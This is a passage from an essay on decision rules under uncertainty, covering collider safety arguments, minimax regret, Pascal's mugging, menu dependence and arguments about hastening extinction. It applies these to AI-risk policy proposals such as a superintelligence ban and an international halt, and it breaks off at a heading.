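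This comparison has a weakness because particles made by cosmic rays fly on at great speed, while those made by a collider may be slow enough to stay in the Earth. Physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. If such black holes could consume the Earth quickly, they would have destroyed these stars long ago.

The physicists' reasons for thinking colliders were safe changed. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), they gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. New theories then suggested that the LHC might. Physicists then relied on the prediction that tiny black holes evaporate, which no experiment had directly confirmed, and later also on the dense stars.

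Opponents of the LHC also lost in court. An American appeal failed in 2010 because the plaintiff had not shown a "credible threat of harm", as Calamia (2010) reported in Discover. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) rejected the case of a woman who feared that the Earth might have less than five years left, because she had not explained coherently how the collider could destroy it.

The same argument applied at first to both particle colliders and AI, but physicists could answer it with the cosmic-ray evidence. AI developers have no comparable evidence, because we don't know of billions of planets that survived the arrival of machines more capable than their inhabitants.

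### Why strong evidence may not be enough

Even the physicists could not reduce the chance of disaster to zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

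Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Ord and colleagues think flaws are at least that common. One strangelet analysis used about 30 steps to reach its estimate of less than two in a billion per year, and the possibility of an error in any of them could contribute more to the overall risk than the estimate does.

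RHIC's safety case did have a gap. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, tried to correct for this using the ages of planets and stars, and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replied that their correction also contained a fundamental error.

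The largest regret from running the collider stays at 99.9, however small the remaining risk, as long as the table includes the dangerous state. Anyone who wants to follow minimax regret and still allow colliders needs a reason to exclude that state even though they aren't certain it is impossible.

### Does every option have a catastrophe?

Sunstein (2002) raises a broader problem for precaution in *The Paralyzing Principle*. He argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because every course carries some risk. If regulators test new drugs for longer, they protect some patients from dangerous drugs but keep other patients waiting for a cure. If they ban nuclear power, people may burn more coal.

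One of Sunstein's examples is the American limit on arsenic in drinking water. In the worst case, keeping the old limit of 50 parts per billion might lead to over 100 deaths a year. A limit of 10 would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. The expense could itself lead to deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein mentions 30 possible deaths, without endorsing the figure. A regulator who refused to accept any possible deaths could not choose either limit.

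Minimax regret avoids this paralysis. Counting only lives, and treating the two extreme combinations as the states, the regrets are:

| Option | New limit saves 100, expense costs none | New limit saves 6, expense costs 30 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old limit | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Adopt the new limit | 0 | 24 | 24 |

The rule selects the new limit, and it ranks any set of options with finite values. But the ranking depends on the most extreme states in the table. In the basic AI example, the largest regret was 90 for proceeding and 10 for restricting. We could add a state in which AI is safe and would prevent extinction from some other cause. Proceeding is worth 10 in that state and restricting is worth −100, so the largest regret of restricting rises to 110 and the rule selects proceeding.

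The earlier comparison of AI with other dangers assumed that people could estimate how likely each was to cause extinction. If they cannot put any limit on either probability, they have to consider both the case in which restricting AI makes extinction certain and the case in which proceeding with AI does.

### Futures worse than extinction

Extinction may not be the most extreme state. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) considers a future in which almost everyone suffers for a billion years, perhaps as slaves of a small ruling group. He argues that risk-averse people may have reason to prefer extinction.

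He imagines a donor choosing between a charity that works for a long, happy future and one that works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Each can change the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. The value of a future is the number of extremely happy years of life it contains, with years of extreme suffering counted as negative.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for a risk-averse donor |
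|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The weights come from a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. The weight of an outcome is the transformed probability of doing at least that well minus the transformed probability of doing better. Here the transformation raises each probability to the power of 1.5. A person with this attitude to risk would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species of birds about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

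With these weights, the miserable future counts nearly five times as much as the happy one, although it is 100 times less likely. Preventing extinction makes both more likely in the same proportion, so the weights imply that the donor should support the charity that hastens extinction. Someone who maximised expected value would support the other charity.

The argument's first three premises are that the morally right choice comes from applying the correct theory of rational choice to moral values, that Buchak's theory is the correct one, and that people should apply it using their own attitude to risk. The fourth is that a moderately risk-averse person who does so will choose to hasten extinction.

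Pettigrew then extends the conclusion to people who are not risk-averse. He imagines eight climbers roped together on a dangerous mountain, where three want to turn back and five want to go on. He thinks their leader should descend. If choices that could harm others should give extra weight to cautious people, and most people are cautious, then even a donor who enjoys risk should support extinction.

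He tests several ways to avoid this conclusion. Great art and science might make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. If they made the happy future more than 2.5 times as good, the donor in the example should support survival, but for a slightly more cautious donor even eight times would not be enough. Changing the probability of extinction makes no difference. If both charities also worked to improve whatever future humanity had, the donor would soon favour survival, though more cautious donors might not.

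Another way to avoid the argument's conclusion is to reject Buchak's theory, because it can lead a birdwatcher to choose two safe trips with 98 new species in total over two risky ones that together guarantee 100. In an earlier version of the paper, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) replies that a birdwatcher who knew about both choices in advance would plan for them together and pick the risky pair. He ends that version by saying that he cannot find a flaw in the argument but hopes there is one. In the later version, he says he does not know what to conclude and hopes readers will not change where they donate.

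Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, dispute both the premises and the conclusion. They think a duty not to expose others to significant risks of harm without consent explains why many people would want the climbers' leader to descend more naturally than extra weight for the cautious does. They claim only that such a duty fits popular intuitions better, not that it exists. They also argue that someone who fears a miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarian rule. For the same reduction in the risk of misery, making better futures more likely is preferable to making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. In practice, attempts to hasten extinction would probably involve war, weapons or dangerous AI, all of which could make lasting misery more likely.

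### What carries over to minimax regret

Pettigrew's argument uses probabilities and risk aversion, so it does not apply directly to minimax regret. With the values he assigns to the outcomes, ending humanity has a regret of 10¹⁹ − 10⁴ if the future would have been happy, and continuing has a regret of 10¹⁹ + 10⁴ if the future turns out to be miserable. Minimax regret therefore selects extinction, but by a tiny margin. If the happy future were even 1% better, the rule would select survival. Maximin would select extinction no matter how good the happy future was.

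The option that Kowalczyk and Venkatesh recommend breaks the near-tie. Suppose a happy future is worth 100, a miserable one −100 and extinction 0. Working to prevent misery reduces the value of the outcome by 5 and has a 10% chance of turning a miserable future into a happy one.

| Option | Regret if the future would be happy | Regret if it would be miserable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 0 | 100 | 100 |
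| End humanity | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Continue and work to prevent misery | 5 | 85 | 85 |

The last option is best as long as the work has more than a 2.5% chance of succeeding.

Lasting misery causes more trouble for the argument about AI, because it could follow from either choice. AI might let a small group rule everyone forever. A government strong enough to enforce a permanent ban on AI might do the same, and AI might have prevented it. If lasting misery is worth −1,000 and we add one state at a time, the results are:

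| States in the table | Largest regret of proceeding | Largest regret of restricting | Selected option |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is safe, or AI causes extinction | 90 | 10 | Restrict |
| Add: AI would prevent another extinction | 90 | 110 | Proceed |
| Add: AI leads to lasting misery | 1,000 | 110 | Restrict |
| Add: restriction leads to lasting misery | 1,000 | 1,010 | Proceed |

Each addition reverses the choice, although nobody has learned anything about how likely these states are.

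### Which threats should count?

Defenders of worst-case rules usually answer this objection by considering only outcomes that are plausible enough. Gardiner requires outcomes to be realistic, but people can apply that test and reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether they regard extinction by AI as realistic or as science fiction. Two more definite tests are whether anyone has described how the disaster would happen and whether experts take it seriously.

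Ord and colleagues argue that their reasoning does not forbid dropping a pencil, because nobody knows of a mechanism by which dropping one could end the world. Not dropping it therefore seems just as likely to end the world, and the expected losses cancel out. A similar reply works for minimax regret without probabilities. If dropping the pencil has a tiny benefit b and the end of the world is a loss of L, the largest regret is L − b for dropping it and L + b for holding on to it, so the rule lets people drop it. The rule might also permit sending messages to other stars, since a reply could save humanity as easily as an invasion could destroy it.

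Particle colliders show that having a mechanism for a disaster is not enough to make it likely. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a strangelet disaster at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider required that strangelets exist, that they be reasonably stable, that they have a negative charge (though theory strongly favoured a positive one), and that the collider be able to produce them. Physicists could describe every step while thinking the whole sequence extremely unlikely.

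The German Federal Constitutional Court held that a warning must do more than describe a disaster. It must fit the established knowledge of its field and deal with attempts to refute it. It cannot depend on a chain of causes that someone has made up for the purpose and nobody can check independently. The court applied these requirements even to warnings that the Earth could be destroyed, because otherwise people could stop any research project by inventing a suitable disaster.

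For warnings that meet the requirements, though, the court was strict. Science must have practically excluded an apocalyptic outcome. If scientists are discussing an intelligible way it could happen, or experts cannot completely rule one out, the state must take suitable precautions, and must refrain if it is itself helping to create the risk. The ruling concerned physics, but its standard is a useful one to try on AI:

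| Test | Dropping a pencil | Collider | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone described a mechanism? | No | Yes | Yes, in outline |
| Does existing evidence count strongly against it? | No mechanism to test | Yes | No |
| Do many experts consider it a real danger? | No | No | Yes |

The outline for AI is the sequence Tokson broke into parts, which starts with a more capable system, then moves to conflicting goals, then to extinction. Researchers can look for unintended goals in existing systems, but the last step, extinction, is much harder to check. Someone who required independent evidence for every step could still reject the scenario.

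Expert support distinguishes AI from the collider more clearly. The German court noted that even the scientists who thought a collider disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted it. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, by contrast, at least 38% gave a probability of 10% or more to outcomes as bad as extinction. But experts can have interests of their own. Four of the five members of the group that wrote the LHC's 2008 safety review worked at CERN. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team assess a risk while another tries to show that it is real.

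AI therefore passes the tests better than colliders do, but so do some other dangers, such as an engineered pandemic. People can describe how one might kill everyone, and experts worry about it. If AI might prevent such a pandemic, that state stays in the decision table too, and applying the threshold isn't enough to justify restricting AI.

### Does a threshold bring probabilities back?

Sunstein objected to Gardiner that nobody can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic without some idea of its probability. His objection applies to these tests too, because a coherent story can still be extremely unlikely. The German court explicitly combined a test of coherence with a test of probability. The coherence test is the same for every threat, but the probability that obliges a state to act falls as the possible harm grows, which resembles an expected-value calculation.

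However, applying a threshold takes much less information than a full calculation. People who cannot say whether the risk from AI is 0.1% or 20% may still agree that it is above one in a million. They can include the dangerous state without settling on a figure.

But with a sharp threshold of, say, one in a million, a threat slightly less likely than that counts for nothing, while one slightly more likely counts in full. The result also depends on whether people describe the danger as one threat or several. Ten separate AI disasters, each with a chance of one in two million, would all fall below the threshold, though the chance that one of them happens is about five in a million. Minimax regret without a threshold does not have this problem.

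Using a range of probabilities avoids the sharp line. If the chance of a collider disaster is between zero and some upper limit, then by the earlier formula, minimax regret allows the collider as long as that limit is below 0.2%. The physicists' evidence puts the limit well below 0.2%, even after allowing for mistakes. AI has larger benefits, so its threshold is 20%, and some experts' estimates are higher than that.

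These limits assume that extinction is only 1,000 times as bad as losing the collider. Someone who counts all future generations might say it is a billion times as bad. An upper limit of one in a million on the probability of extinction would then be too high for minimax regret to allow the collider. Expected value would also forbid it if the probability were actually one in a million. People who value the future that highly therefore face the problem of parallel cases under either rule.

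## Can the rule be exploited by inventing threats or options?

The people who feared that a collider might destroy the Earth were sincere, but someone could invent a disaster to influence a decision. Minimax regret is vulnerable to this because a state with no support counts as much as any other once it is in the table. Someone could also influence the decision by proposing an option that nobody will choose.

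### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars. The stranger claims that our world is a computer simulation and that, unless he is paid, he will use magic powers from outside it to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a compact way to write huge numbers. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, it is a tower of powers containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and with four it is far larger.

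The stranger is almost certainly lying, but someone who maximises expected value has to multiply the tiny probability that he isn't by the number of deaths. Yudkowsky had in mind a formal method that gives higher probabilities to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can describe. Since 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write, the threat's probability shrinks far more slowly than the number of victims grows. Yudkowsky thought it absurd to pay, but worried that an AI built to reason this way would do so. He had no satisfactory solution.

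*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger both has magic powers and will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is therefore 100 − 1 = 99 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

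### How expected value can resist

Suppose a mugger demands 5 units and threatens a loss of N. Someone maximising expected value pays if the probability that the threat is genuine, multiplied by N, is more than 5. The result depends on how that probability changes as the threat grows:

| Probability that the threat is genuine | Expected loss from refusing | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One in a quadrillion for every N | N ÷ 1 quadrillion | Pay if N is above 5 quadrillion |
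| 1/√N | √N | Pay if N is above 25 |
| 1/N | 1 | Refuse |
| 1/N² | 1/N | Refuse |

In the last two rows, the mugger gains nothing by making a larger threat. Pascal reasons this way at first, giving the mugger perhaps a one-in-1,000 chance of returning with 100 livres but a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning. Pascal loses his wallet only after he agrees to use the same probability for every promise, however generous.

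The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why the probability should fall in proportion to N. Very few people can decide the fate of N others, so anyone who seems to have that power should doubt it more as N grows. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this penalty could make people dismiss hypotheses that are probable enough to take seriously.

### Why minimax regret pays

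Minimax regret doesn't use the probability at all:

| Option | Mugger is bluffing | Threat is genuine | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Refuse | 0 | −N | N − 5 |

Someone who follows the rule pays whenever N is above 10. The mugger can demand anything up to half of the loss he threatens, and he doesn't need magic powers or enormous numbers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that if large unsupported claims can control a person's decisions, other people will hear about it and make more such claims.

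Promises can also exploit the rule. Before he mentions magic, Bostrom's mugger offers to come back the next day with ten times the value of the wallet. Pascal refuses, but someone minimising maximum regret would accept, because the largest possible regret is one wallet's value from handing it over and nine times that from keeping it. Someone following maximin would keep the wallet, because the worst result of handing it over is to lose it. Minimax regret is therefore vulnerable to both threats and promises, while maximin is vulnerable only to threats.

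One defence is to commit in advance to ignoring all threats, so that nobody has a reason to make them. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that this works against Yudkowsky's mugger but not against Bostrom's, who offers a trade. The commitment also does not apply to dangers that nobody is using to extract money, such as an asteroid or an AI that escapes control.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his expected value estimates, and they discuss how far this would help him plan to avoid future muggings. Planning ahead does little for someone who minimises maximum regret. Suppose a policy of paying would attract 100 muggers, who take 500 units in total. If just one of them might be able to carry out a threat of more than 1,000 units, minimax regret still favours paying them all over paying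 none.

### Rival muggers

Now suppose a second mugger threatens to cause a loss of 1,000 if the victim pays the first, who has also threatened a loss of 1,000:

| Option | Both are bluffing | Only the first is genuine | Only the second is genuine | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the first mugger | −5 | −5 | −1,005 | 1,005 |
| Refuse | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | 995 |

The victim should now refuse. But if the first mugger raises his threat to 1,011, the largest regret from refusing becomes 1,006 and the victim should pay. The second mugger can then raise his own threat, and so on. The decision depends on who names the larger number, even if one mugger is much more believable than the other.

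The victim can add this state to the table without meeting a second mugger. Critics of Pascal's wager have long pointed out that many gods are possible. Yudkowsky mentions a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. Under expected value, two opposite threats of the same size cancel out only if they are equally likely. Otherwise, a tiny difference in probability, multiplied by an enormous number, can determine the choice. Under minimax regret, they cancel out whatever their probabilities are.

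Always adding the opposite of any threat would protect people from muggers. But they would then also have to add a state in which restricting AI causes extinction, and the argument for restriction would fail.

### When every option has infinite regret

If a mugger can threaten a loss of any size, the table needs a state for each possible threat. Each loss is finite, but the losses have no upper limit, so the maximum regret from refusing is infinite. If the second mugger's threats have no limit either, the maximum regret from paying is also infinite, and minimax regret doesn't favour either option.

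Regret can also be infinite within a single state. Suppose a genie grants people as many happy years as they ask for. Whatever number they choose, they could have chosen any larger one, so their regret is infinite. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, exclude such cases by assuming that the values of the available options have an upper limit. For simplicity, they also assume a finite number of states, which prevents the problem with the muggers.

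The argument about AI needs a similar limit: a single cap, across all the states, on how valuable the future could be. Suppose there were no cap, and humanity's future could contain any finite number of happy lives. Proceeding could destroy a future of any finite size if AI is dangerous, and a permanent ban could forfeit one of any finite size if AI is safe and humanity needs it to reach the best futures. Both options would then have infinite maximum regret, even though extinction is a finite loss in every state.

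### Fanaticism and the cost of avoiding it

Philosophers call a theory of choice fanatical if it prefers a large enough benefit, however unlikely, to a modest benefit that is certain. Maximising expected value is fanatical if there is no limit on how good or bad outcomes can be.

A series of steps that each seem reasonable leads to fanaticism, which most people find hard to accept. Suppose a treatment would certainly save 1,000 people. A 99% chance of saving 10,000 seems better, and a 98.01% chance of saving 100,000 seems better still. Each step multiplies the number of people by ten and the probability by 0.99. After 1,375 steps, the probability is below one in a million. To reject this final gamble, someone must either turn down a tenfold increase at some step because it would make success slightly less likely, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better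 than C.

When the probabilities are unknown, minimax regret is more extreme than fanaticism, because it recommends an action whenever the possible benefit is more than twice the cost, even if that benefit isn't enormous.

One way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how much any outcome can matter. If no loss can exceed a quadrillion, and a threat has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being genuine, the expected loss is at most 1 and nobody should accept a loss of 5 to avoid it. But further losses near the limit then hardly count. Suppose the badness of n deaths is n/(n + 8 billion), which is always less than 1. Preventing 80 million deaths is then worth more than preventing an increase from 800 billion deaths to 8 trillion.

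A limit on losses also prevents infinite regret, but a mugger can still exploit minimax regret by demanding up to half of the largest loss that the limit allows.

People could instead ignore very small probabilities. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests there might be a principled reason to do so, because such probabilities violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory. But it concedes that the cut-off would still be somewhat arbitrary. A single vote is also very unlikely to decide a national election, yet many people think high stakes can make voting worthwhile.

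A third approach applies a kind of plausibility threshold by excluding claims that have no evidence behind them. It suits minimax regret because it removes the invented state from the decision table. Bostrom's mugger argues that his word must count for at least a little, but this approach requires more than that to include a claim.

But some muggers don't need to invent anything. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the realistic, though extremely small, chance that everyday actions affect what happens to humanity. Someone who excluded only claims without evidence would still have to consider his argument.

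Halpern and Leung's method is more gradual. The chooser gives each hypothesis a weight from 0 to 1, multiplies each option's regret under that hypothesis by the weight, and picks the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. Evidence reduces the weight of hypotheses that fit it badly. If "the mugger is bluffing" has a weight of 1 and "the threat is genuine" has a weight of one in a million, the victim should pay 5 only to avoid a loss of more than about 5 million, so a mugger who can name any number can still get paid by threatening a larger loss.

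### Is the argument about AI a mugging?

People who worry about AI are sometimes accused of Pascal's mugging, because they appeal to an enormous loss that may never happen. The usual reply is that the probability of the loss isn't tiny. Even the sceptical group's estimate in the adversarial collaboration, 0.12%, is about 12 trillion times the probability that Pascal, in Bostrom's story, assigns to the mugger keeping his promise.

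This reply is good for someone who maximises expected value, but awkward for someone who favours minimax regret on the grounds that nobody can credibly say how probable the danger is. If people know nothing about either probability, the tables for AI and for the mugger have the same form. Treating the two cases differently requires knowing at least that one danger is far more credible than the other.

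A range of probabilities can express this. If the chance that the threat is genuine is between zero and one in 10 quadrillion, minimax regret favours paying 5 only if the threatened loss is above 100 quadrillion. For the ranges of AI risk in the earlier table, extinction had to be only 2 to 200 times as bad as losing AI's benefits, depending on the range. The argument about AI therefore doesn't need the astronomical numbers that the mugger's argument relies on.

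The reply is also stronger for humanity as a whole than for individuals. If AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, governments acting together might reduce that risk by several percentage points. A person who donates $5 to AI safety research might reduce it by less than one part in a trillion, so their decision is much more like the one posed by the stranger in the pub.

### Adding an option that nobody chooses

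An extra option can change the decision even if everyone agrees about the states. Suppose governments can proceed with AI or slow down, and someone then proposes stopping altogether:

| Option | Value if AI is dangerous | Value if AI is safe | Largest regret before "stop" is added | Largest regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Slow down | 6 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Stop | 9 | 0 | Not available | 10 |

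When the only options are proceeding and slowing down, minimax regret selects proceeding. Adding the option to stop makes it select slowing down, even though there is no new evidence about AI and stopping itself is not chosen. Stopping raises the best available value in the dangerous state from 6 to 9, so the regret from proceeding in that state is now 9. The largest regret from slowing down is still 7, because it occurs when AI is safe. This sensitivity to which options are available is called menu dependence.

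Adding an option doesn't change how expected value or maximin ranks the existing ones. For someone who maximises expected value, proceeding is better than slowing down if the probability of danger is below about 54%, whether or not stopping is possible. If stopping is possible, slowing down is never the best option, because proceeding is best below about 53% and stopping is best above that. Minimax regret therefore selects an option that nobody who maximises expected value with a definite probability would choose. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* gives another example.

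People on either side could exploit menu dependence by proposing an extreme policy that they don't expect anyone to adopt. The table shows what happens if they add one more option to the three above:

| Added option | Its value if dangerous | Its value if safe | Largest regret of proceeding | Slowing down | Stopping | Added option | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9 | 7 | 10 | – | Slow down |
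| Race ahead | −10 | 14 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 19 | Proceed |
| Ban all powerful computers | 20 | −20 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 30 | Stop |

Anderson and Zachary prove that this is a general problem. If an option is better than all the others in at least one scenario, someone can make minimax regret select it by adding a suitable decoy. The decoy has to be even better in that scenario, but bad enough in other scenarios that the rule doesn't select the decoy itself.

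The same thing can happen when a government chooses which of several projects to build. In one example, minimax regret selects only project Y when X, Y and Z are on offer, but selects both X and Y if Z is withdrawn. A company could therefore keep a rival's project from going ahead by proposing one of its own that the government won't build.

### Chernoff's and Milnor's objections

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff argued that menu dependence is a serious fault, because a reasonable rule should not let an undesirable option affect the choice among the others. Savage agreed that it would be absurd to call an option the best under a menu-dependent rule. He compared it to telling a butcher that you will have a duck instead of a chicken because there are geese for sale.

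Savage did not think this ruled out minimax regret, because he defended it only as a rule of thumb and knew nobody who claimed that it selects the best option. He also thought menu dependence was natural in a group. A banquet committee that is about to agree on chicken might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck, because the members who want goose would lose too much if the committee kept to chicken.

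In *Games Against Nature* (1951), John Milnor listed conditions that a good rule might satisfy and checked which rules meet them. One condition is row adjunction. If a rule selects option X and a new option Z becomes available, the rule may switch to Z but not to any other option (TU Delft, *Lecture Slides Chapter 10*, 2010). Minimax regret violates this condition. Maximin satisfies it but violates bonus invariance, the condition that Palmini used to defend the safe minimum standard.

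Each of the three simplest rules for choosing without known probabilities fails one of these tests:

| Rule | Can an unchosen new option change the choice? | Can a bonus paid in one state, whatever people choose, change it? | Can splitting one state into several change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | No | Yes | No |
| Minimax regret | Yes | No | No |
| Expected value with equal probabilities | No | No | Yes |

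Combining the regrets differently doesn't solve the problem. Anderson and Zachary consider rules that minimise a continuous function of an option's regrets, where a larger regret never makes the option look better. If such a rule is not menu-dependent and there are at least three options, it must be equivalent to maximising expected value with some set of probabilities. People could therefore remove menu dependence from this kind of rule only by acting as if they had the probabilities that minimax regret was meant to avoid.

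Comparing two options at a time doesn't help either. Suppose there are three possible dangers from AI and three safety programmes, with these values:

| Programme | First danger | Second danger | Third danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 6 |

If only A and B are available, the largest regret is 3 for A and 6 for B, so A wins. In the same way, B beats C and C beats A. An official who controls the order of the comparisons can therefore choose the winner. If A is compared with B first and the winner with C, the result is C. If B is compared with C first and the winner with A, the result is A.

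Minimax regret therefore cannot rank policies independently of which other policies are available. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player who minimises regret is indifferent between three of her four actions. When one of the three becomes unavailable, she is no longer indifferent between the other two.

### Stoye's axioms and the case for menu dependence

In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011), the economist Jörg Stoye treated menu dependence as a way to detect ambiguity rather than as a mistake. Ambiguity here means uncertainty that a person can't reduce to a single set of probabilities. In his account, a change in which options a person prefers can reveal ambiguity when it results from adding other options that the person doesn't choose.

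Stoye replaces the requirement that unchosen options never matter with weaker axioms. One says that a new option can change the choice among the old ones only if it is strictly better than all of them in at least one state. For example, adding a policy worth 5 in both states couldn't change the choice between proceeding and slowing down, because slowing down is worth 6 if AI is dangerous and proceeding is worth 10 if AI is safe. The rule would select the new policy itself, however, because its largest regret is 5. Adding the option of stopping can change the choice between proceeding and slowing down, because stopping is the best option if AI is dangerous.

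Another axiom applies when each option's value is the same in every state, so uncertainty doesn't matter. In that case, a new option can't change the choice unless the rule selects it. Stoye's axioms therefore limit manipulation but don't prevent it. Someone can't change the result by adding an option that would be pointless in every state, but can still change it by adding one that is excellent in one state and terrible in the others. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps the axiom about strictly better options in a version of minimax regret designed to stop people from abandoning their plans when evidence arrives.

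The main defence of menu dependence is that the size of a mistake depends on what else people could have done, as in the asteroid example. Maximin avoids menu dependence by ignoring what was possible, but for the same reason a hopeless state can reverse its recommendation. In the AI example, people who proceeded and suffered a disaster would find their decision harder to defend if they could have stopped.

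This shows that a new option can make a mistake worse, but not that it should change which of two other policies people choose. Slowing down and proceeding each give the same results as before. Someone who cares only about those results has no reason to switch, but someone who has to answer to critics afterwards might.

How easily a decoy can change the result depends on how far apart the options' largest regrets are. In the basic AI table, the largest regret was 90 for proceeding and 10 for restricting. To make the rule select proceeding, someone would have to add a policy worth more than 90 if AI is safe, which is more than nine times the benefit of proceeding. That policy would also have to be bad enough in the dangerous state that the rule wouldn't select it. A close choice, such as the one between proceeding and slowing down, is much easier to manipulate.

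Governments can exclude some decoys by considering only options that they could carry out, but people disagree about which options those are. Stopping belongs in the table only if countries could enforce a worldwide halt to AI development. The rule selects slowing down when stopping is included and proceeding when it is left out. Two governments that agree completely about the dangers and benefits of AI, and about the effects of slowing down, could therefore disagree about whether to slow down because only one of them believes that a halt is possible.

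## Which AI policies would the rule favour?

People who propose AI policies also disagree about whether countries could enforce a worldwide halt. Recent proposals range from a permanent ban on superintelligence to measures that leave AI companies largely free to build what they like. The proposals don't use minimax regret, but each would be a serious mistake in some scenario, and the rule compares those mistakes.

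### A permanent ban

In September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders and the congressman Greg Casar announced a bill to outlaw superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Anyone who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. The ban itself would be permanent, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

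People would regret the ban most if superintelligence would have been safe. ITIF (2026), an American think tank for science and technology policy, objects that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower families' costs. In the earlier example of a very good future worth 1,000 units, a permanent ban had a regret of 1,000. But if a later Congress repealed the ban because AI had turned out to be safe, the regret would be only the benefits lost during the delay.

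The ban might also cover AI that people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill outlaws any system with even one "precursor" trait, one that could lead to superintelligence. One of the six listed traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and Sanders and Casar say today's models can already automate it.

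The broader the ban, the more people lose if AI is safe. Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. People would give up less under this bill than under the full ban, but they would regret choosing it if a dangerous system emerged in some other way.

### An international halt

A national ban may achieve little if other countries keep building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. It therefore proposes a worldwide halt led by the United States and China.

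The agreement would prohibit anyone from training an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring, and smaller projects would require neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced chips together outside a monitored facility. Researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, so the agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms. People could still use existing AI.

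The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. According to the proposal, the drawbacks would include forgoing useful AI, giving up America's technological lead, imposing costs on industry and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. The proposal also describes a halt as creating some routes to authoritarian rule, though it describes that danger as greater on the current course.

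The worst mistake would be to halt AI development and end up with a lasting tyranny that proceeding would have avoided. Someone who could rule that out might regret the halt most if AI would have been safe anyway.

If a secret project killed everyone despite the agreement, and no other policy would have prevented this, the regret of the halt would be only the benefits that people gave up, as with the asteroid that nobody could deflect. But if proceeding openly would have produced a safe AI that could stop the secret project, the regret would include the loss from extinction.

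### Slowing down by weeks or months

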